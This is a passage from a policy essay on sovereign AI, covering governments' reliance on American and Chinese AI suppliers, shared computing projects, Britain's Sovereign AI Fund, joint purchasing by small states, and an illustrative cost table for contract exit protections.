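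The index contains some evidence that governments are becoming less dependent on foreign companies. Between the two editions, the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37%, and the share of infrastructure projects using Nvidia chips fell from 52% to 45%. However, governments do not always disclose their partners. CNAS also still finds it hard to imagine a public computing project outside China without American technology in the near term.

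Few national projects have built on Chinese models so far, although many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. A government that uses one to escape US control may seem to be inviting Chinese control instead. Of the 25 model projects that disclose what they built on, 14 used Llama. CNAS found models built on Chinese ones in six countries, including the United Arab Emirates, which had promised the US that it would cut its AI ties with China.

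A Chinese company cannot switch off a model that a ministry has downloaded and runs itself. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a letter in which an American start-up association proposes stricter rules for models that a company in a rival state controls or runs remotely than for public weights that users run locally. Local copies may still contain hidden flaws or a political slant, and Beijing could stop its companies from publishing the next version. A cautious ministry can test a Chinese model before using it, or use Llama, Mistral's models or Apertus for routine work and accept weaker results.

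### Sharing computers between countries

Countries can buy computing power together when they cannot afford enough alone. The EU's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion and start four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster that size would cost $3–5 billion. They add that Europe would still import the chips and pay about twice the American price for electricity.

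India and the Emirates plan to build an 8-exaflop supercomputer in India, according to Joshi (2026) in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment. The Emirates will fund it, and the American company Cerebras is a partner. Indian rules will govern the machine, and its data must stay in India. India's main public computing programme already had 38,000 AI chips in early 2026, all from American firms.

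The supercomputer gives India more capacity and a partner besides the United States, but it does not free India from American export rules and may create a new dependence. According to Joshi, G42 wants to build, own and operate similar sites for other governments, which might then depend on an Emirati company instead of an American one. They would need the same notice and exit clauses from G42.

Joshi argues that complete AI sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries and recommends that they manage their dependence instead. Another essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) also finds control of the whole AI stack unrealistic and favours openness and systems that work together. Joshi credits the Emirates with gaining leverage over Washington by hosting American supercomputers and investing in American companies. But those investments give the Emirates a stake in the companies' success, so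 a policy that secures access to AI can make a government less willing to regulate it.

### National developers and Britain's Sovereign AI Fund

Britain launched a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund in April 2026 to invest in British AI companies. It typically puts in £1–10 million and can offer time on public supercomputers. By July it had bought shares in four companies that work on AI hardware, self-learning systems, drug discovery and new materials.

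Companies like these could give ministries a British alternative for some tasks, but £500 million will not create a rival to OpenAI. That sum is less than 1% of what Anthropic raised in its stock-market listing. Britain's public supercomputer Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that one frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. They conclude that Britain is paying for skilled people and the ability to run and test models, rather than for a place at the frontier.

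A national model can also help other countries. South Korea's government helped fund A.X K1, a 519-billion-parameter model from a group led by SK Telecom. The group trained it on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips and published it for anyone to use or modify. A government that cannot afford to train a model could keep A.X K1 as a fallback, though CNAS finds that all such models are far behind the frontier.

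However, a national developer gives its own government a stake. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's draft AI Act and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had Mistral to protect, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral at the time. The three governments also worried more broadly about European competitiveness. The final Act included binding rules. Even so, this is a clearer case of governments resisting regulation with a company's interests in mind than any known case involving an OpenAI partnership.

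Britain's fund could create a similar conflict over copyright. Creative industry representatives fear that the fund will back companies that train on copyrighted work without permission, and ministers have not yet settled the law. One of the four companies, Isomorphic Labs, is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, so supporting "British AI" can mean supporting a company in the same group as a frontier developer.

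Owning shares in a domestic AI company could make Britain more lenient about rules that apply to every developer, because the domestic company will ask for the same relief as the foreign ones. The risk is smaller in decisions about OpenAI alone, where ministers might even be harsher because it is a foreign rival. Britain can reduce this conflict of interest by keeping each investment small and letting managers outside the ministries choose the companies. It could also support developers by buying their products, which gives it no shares to protect.

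### How small states could obtain better terms

OpenAI can refuse Malta a clause more easily than it can refuse Germany one. But Malta does not have to negotiate for the rights in the Data Act, which apply throughout the EU. States outside the EU have to rely more on competition between suppliers. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes emerging economies and middle powers as increasingly important customers and suppliers, and says the United States probably has limited time to shape how AI spreads. A developer that wants to win these markets early has a reason to offer decent terms.

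Small states can gain bargaining power by buying jointly. Suppose meeting a set of exit terms would cost a developer a one-time 5 million, and each small state's contract would earn it 3 million. The developer would refuse the terms for one state, but would gain 25 million by meeting them for ten that bought together. Countries in Latin America and the Caribbean have bought vaccines jointly through the Pan American Health Organization since the late 1970s.

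The developer may try to break up the group by offering one member a lab or a better price. The states could agree in advance that none will accept weaker exit terms in a separate deal. They should also choose at least two suppliers, or a single cut-off could stop services in all ten countries. Agreeing on shared requirements takes time, so joint purchasing suits ordinary office tools better than urgent cyber defence.

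### A ministry offered two free years

Suppose a developer offers a ministry free licences for two years, and the ministry connects the model to its records. Moving to another supplier at the end would cost 25 million: 12 million to rebuild connections and instructions, 6 million to recover and convert records, 4 million to retrain staff and 3 million to run both systems temporarily. If the service stopped without warning, the ministry would also go six months without a replacement, at a cost of 4 million a month, bringing the total to 49 million.

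In this example, a right to export everything in a usable format would save 5 million on records and 5 million on rebuilding. A tested open-weight fallback would save another 4 million on rebuilding and shorten an interruption to half a month. The table gives the resulting costs in millions. These figures are illustrative and leave out the cost of the fallback itself.

| Protection | Planned move | Developer stops the service | Washington orders a cut-off |
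|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 49 | 49 |
| Right to export records, instructions and tests | 15 | 39 | 39 |
| Six months' notice from the developer | 25 | 25 | 49 |
| Tested open-weight fallback | 21 | 23 | 23 |
| Limit on the renewal price | 25 | 49 | 49 |
| Export, notice and fallback together | 11 | 11 | 13 |

If the developer withdraws, the notice clause saves 24 million, almost as much as the fallback's 26 million, but it gives no protection against an order from Washington. The export clause saves 10 million in every case and should cost very little, so the ministry should ask for it first. The ministry must also make regular copies, since a right to export is of little use once the service is gone. A limit on the renewal price would make staying cheaper but would not reduce the cost of leaving, so the ministry would be no less dependent.

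The fallback is the only protection that, on its own, greatly reduces the cost of an order from Washington. At 4 million a year, it would cost the ministry 8 million over the two years. With a 5% chance of a sudden cut-off in that time, the fallback would save 1.3 million on average, plus 4 million if the ministry later chose to move. That is too little to justify the expense for one ministry that uses the model as an office assistant. If four ministries shared the servers and staff, each would pay about 2 million and the fallback would be worth having. A ministry that uses the model to pay benefits might want its own, because each month without service would do much more harm.

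A ministry in the EU would start with some of this protection. The Data Act expressly lets customers take their data when they leave after a free offer, but the ministry should make sure the contract does not call the two years a test version. The Act's ban on switching charges would save the ministry nothing, because the whole 25 million is the cost of its own work.
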